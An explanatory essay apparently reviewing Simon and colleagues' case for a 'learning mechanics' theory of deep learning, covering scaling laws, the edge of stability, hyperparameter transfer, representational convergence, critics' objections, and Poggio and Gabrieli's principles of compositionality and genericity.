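Scaling laws, which came from experiments, are the best-known regularities in deep learning. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models and fitted this formula to their losses:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L is the average loss per token, using natural logarithms. The 1.69 is the estimated loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite network and finite data.

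For DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, the formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99. For roughly the same amount of computation, it predicts a lower loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.93 for a network with a quarter of the parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind built this network, Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher on nearly every test. The formula had made a quantitative prediction about a system much larger than those used to fit it, as one would want from a law.

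But the constants are less certain than they look. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the data they could recover from a published graph, and got exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37 and a floor of 1.82. More importantly, nobody knows why the loss follows a power law. Simon and colleagues list explanations based on the geometry of the data, on the way networks pack features together, and on tasks whose parts vary widely in importance. None can reliably predict the exponents for realistic networks before training. *Thoughts on Learning Mechanics* calls this a good test for any theory, because each exponent depends on the data, the architecture and the training method.

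### The edge of stability

Another regularity concerns the step size in gradient descent. Near the bottom of a valley, the loss in one direction is roughly ½ax², where x is the distance from the bottom and a is the curvature. The slope is ax, so a step of size η moves x to

x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x

Each step multiplies x by 1 − ηa, where η is the step size and a is the curvature. The distance from the bottom shrinks if this factor is between −1 and 1, which requires a to be less than 2/η. For a step size of 0.01, the threshold is 200. At a curvature of 190 the factor is −0.9, so x jumps from one side of the bottom to the other but gets closer with each step. At 210 the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps x is 117 times as far from the bottom as at the start.

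The sharpness of a loss surface is its greatest curvature in any direction. Classical theory recommends a step size small enough to keep the sharpness below the threshold. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that the sharpness typically rises to the threshold anyway. They trained a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a step size of 0.01, and the sharpness rose steadily until it reached the threshold, which was 200 at that step size. The parameters then began to oscillate, and about 215 steps later the loss jumped. Instead of diverging, the loss kept falling unevenly while the sharpness hovered at or just above the threshold. In another run, they cut the step size to 2/300 after the sharpness had levelled off at 200. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped near the new threshold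 of 300.

Theorists have since explained why training does not diverge. Suppose the curvature is itself a parameter y, so that the loss is ½yx². Gradient descent lowers y by η·½x² at each step. With η = 0.01, y = 210 and x = 1, y falls by only 0.005. Once the oscillation has grown to x = 50, a single step lowers y by 12.5, to 197.5, and the oscillation begins to shrink. In a real network, third-order terms in the loss have the same effect. Cohen and others have used this to predict the path of the parameters closely, by adding a curvature penalty to gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It is still unclear why the sharpness rises.

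This law is simple, holds for many architectures and contradicts what textbooks assumed, but it applies only to gradient descent on the full data set. Practitioners almost always use small random batches instead. The sharpness then levels off at no fixed value, though step size and batch size still affect where it does.

### Tuning a small network to train a large one

Before training a network, developers must choose its hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate (the step size) and the scale of the starting weights. For the largest models, trying many combinations is too expensive. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) showed that with the usual conventions, the best settings for a small network can be bad for a large one. On one image task, the best learning rate changed roughly tenfold as the network's width went from 256 to 8,192.

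A network with a single number x as input shows why. Its output is x times the sum of vᵢuᵢ over n hidden units, where each uᵢ has a typical size of 1 and each vᵢ is much smaller. A gradient step adds some multiple θ of uᵢ to each vᵢ, so the sum grows by θ(u₁² + … + uₙ²), or about θn. The same learning rate therefore changes the output 32 times as much at width 8,192 as at width 256. Dividing the learning rate for the vᵢ by n removes this effect. The Maximal Update Parametrization makes such corrections in every layer and corresponds to the infinite-width limit in which networks learn features.

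With these corrections, developers can tune a small network and copy the settings to a large one. *Tensor Programs V* reports tuning a model with 40 million parameters and using its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published scores of the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took 7 per cent as much compute as the training. BERT-large, which has 350 million parameters, also beat its published scores when trained with settings from a 13-million-parameter model.

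This is the best evidence that theory can be useful to developers, though beating published scores is a weaker test than beating a baseline tuned with equal care. The theory covers changes of width, while the support for transfer across depth, batch size and training time is experimental. Settings that prevent overfitting, such as weight decay, do not transfer reliably. The mathematics describes very wide networks and does not fully explain why the best settings stabilise at the modest widths that people use.

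### Similar representations in different networks

A single theory can cover many networks only if they solve their tasks in similar ways, and Simon and colleagues cite evidence that they do. For example, image generators with quite different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise.

Their more ambitious example compares networks that learned from different kinds of data. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues gave images to vision models and the images' captions to language models. For each item, they listed its nearest neighbours according to each model and measured how much the two lists overlapped. If a photograph and its caption each have ten neighbours and share three, the score is 0.3. With 1,000 items, chance would give about 0.01. The scores rose as the language models got better at predicting text, which suggests that both kinds of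 model were coming to reflect the same facts about the world.

The highest scores were only about 0.16, however, and Huh and colleagues asked whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with much left to explain. Simon and colleagues acknowledge later work showing that the apparent convergence depends heavily on the measure of similarity. This is the least law-like of the five lines of evidence because it does not yet make quantitative predictions.

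### The main objections

Simon and colleagues answer several objections to their programme, the most obvious being that competent people have sought a theory for decades without finding one. They reply that the large networks worth explaining are recent, that experiments now test ideas quickly, that researchers have arrived from physics and other fields, and that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. These points are true, but they would be equally true if no theory were coming, so the case depends on the five lines of evidence.

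Another objection is that networks simple enough for theorists to analyze are very different from language models. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of language models is a long way off, but argue that partial theories, such as those of hyperparameters, are already useful. *Quick Paper Review* is more critical, saying that the field has mainly explained facts people already knew, that engineers report little use for it in language models, and that toy calculations can yield much of the advice on hyperparameters. In a reply to a comment, its author adds that toy models of how networks store many features in few units use far less mathematics and have led to tools in use at one or more leading AI companies.

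These criticisms mostly concern usefulness. A simple derivation is no worse than a difficult one if it gives the right answer, and many theories begin by explaining known facts, as Newton's did with the regularities in planetary orbits that Johannes Kepler had already published. Still, successful predictions are a stronger reason to trust a theory, and the most impressive one so far, Chinchilla's, came from a fitted curve that nobody could derive.

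Some critics think the field needs a theory of data rather than a theory of learning. One of them, commenting on *Quick Paper Review*, argued that sophisticated theories of learning have had so much trouble with leading language models that the explanation must lie in the data. The reviewer replied that a rock cannot generalise from any amount of data, so the learner must matter too, and asked why anyone should assume that an adequate explanation exists. Simon and colleagues want a theory of both the learner and the data. They list natural data among their open problems and hope that a few summary statistics will be enough. *Thoughts on Learning Mechanics* calls this a particularly interesting problem but finds no satisfying theory of data. The closest work it names is on single-index functions, which are very different from English prose.

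### If AI does the work first

The last objection is that AI systems will work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that people working with AI will probably make the breakthroughs during a transitional period, and that people will need a theory they can understand to oversee AI. *Quick Paper Review* calls this their weakest reply, largely on the grounds that the usefulness of current theory is doubtful.

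AI systems have produced new mathematics, and outsiders have checked some of it. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs when applied twice. Anyone can verify this by expanding the formulas. The same year, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The competition's graders marked Google's answers, while former medallists marked OpenAI's for the company.

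Claims that AI has solved open problems have needed more care. In October 2025 OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it had only found solutions that others had already published. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced a proof for another Erdős problem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches the intended problem. People first had to work out what Erdős had meant, because his wording allowed trivial answers.

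That limitation matters more for a theory of deep learning. Lean could confirm a theorem about gradient descent, but only experiments could show that the theorem's assumptions fit real networks. AI systems might also run those experiments. A theory they found would still show that a theory is attainable, but it would help with oversight only if people could understand it.

### Poggio's two principles

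Simon and colleagues start from the training process, while Poggio and Gabrieli's *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence* (2026) starts from the functions a learner has to learn. It proposes two principles that should apply to brains as well as machines, and compares the state of AI to that of electricity between Alessandro Volta's battery of 1800 and Maxwell's theory of 1864.

Poggio and Gabrieli's first principle, sparse compositionality, is that useful functions are combinations of simple parts, each with only a few inputs. For example, a complete table of a function with eight inputs that can each take ten values has 10⁸ entries. If the function combines the inputs in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, it needs only seven two-input functions. Their tables have 700 entries in total if the intermediate results also take ten values. Poggio and Gabrieli say that every efficiently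 computable function has a structure of this kind, and that this is why deep networks suit real-world problems.

Sparse compositionality is too broad to explain learning by itself. Parity and cryptographic hashes are both efficiently computable, and therefore sparse and compositional. Yet gradient descent cannot learn a random parity over many bits, and nobody expects it to learn a secure hash. Poggio and Gabrieli's second principle, genericity, is needed to distinguish the functions that gradient descent can learn from those it can't. A generic function has simple components that gradient descent can follow, such as a noticeable linear trend, and it has them wherever the zero point of the inputs is placed.

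The three-bit parity x₁x₂x₃, for example, has no linear trend. Adding ½ to each input gives (x₁ + ½)(x₂ + ½)(x₃ + ½), which has the linear terms ¼x₁ + ¼x₂ + ¼x₃. Parity is therefore not generic, because it is hard only for a special choice of zero point. But with k bits the linear coefficients shrink to (½)^(k−1), or about one in 500 million for 30 bits, so a shift of this size does not make long parities easy.

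Poggio and Gabrieli describe genericity as the more conjectural of the two principles. It is precise enough for theorems like those on staircase functions, but, as with other assumptions about data, someone would have to show that language satisfies it. Inferring that from the success of gradient descent would make the explanation circular.

### From training loss to abilities

Even a complete learning mechanics might not explain general intelligence. Loss is an average over all tokens, so it can barely change while a model's abilities change a lot. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to one kind of arithmetic problem, and the probability a model gives the right answer rises from 1 to 99 per cent. The loss on those tokens falls by ln 99, or about 4.6, but the average falls by less than 0.0005. That change would be too small to see on a graph of total loss, where Chinchilla and Gopher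 differ by about 0.06.

*Thoughts on Learning Mechanics* describes the view that a model acquires specific abilities in small, abrupt steps, each shaped like the loss curve of a deep linear network, and that these steps add up to a smooth loss curve. If so, a scaling law could accurately predict how much a model will improve without predicting which abilities it will acquire next.

Some abilities that seem to appear suddenly may be easier to predict. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each right 80 per cent of the time, it solves the whole problem about 11 per cent of the time, but at 95 per cent per step it succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed that several apparent jumps in ability become gradual when one measures partial success. Forecasting this way, however, requires already knowing which steps the task involves and how accuracy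 on them will improve. In 2022 Hong Liu and colleagues found that even language models with the same training loss could perform differently on later tasks.

Simon and colleagues do not claim that their theory would cover all this. They compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of mechanisms inside trained networks to biology, and the study of a model's abilities and goals to psychology. *Quick Paper Review* concludes that learning mechanics would fall short of a theory of deep learning even if it succeeded, because it would not recover the algorithm any particular network has learned. The title of Simon and colleagues' paper does suggest a broader theory than their programme aims for.

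The question of generality is even harder, because it concerns how learning one thing helps with another. The commenter who wanted a theory of data gave the example that writing Python is obviously more like writing Ruby than like designing a jet turbine. It is unclear how anyone could derive that similarity in advance, given only a way to score attempts at each task.
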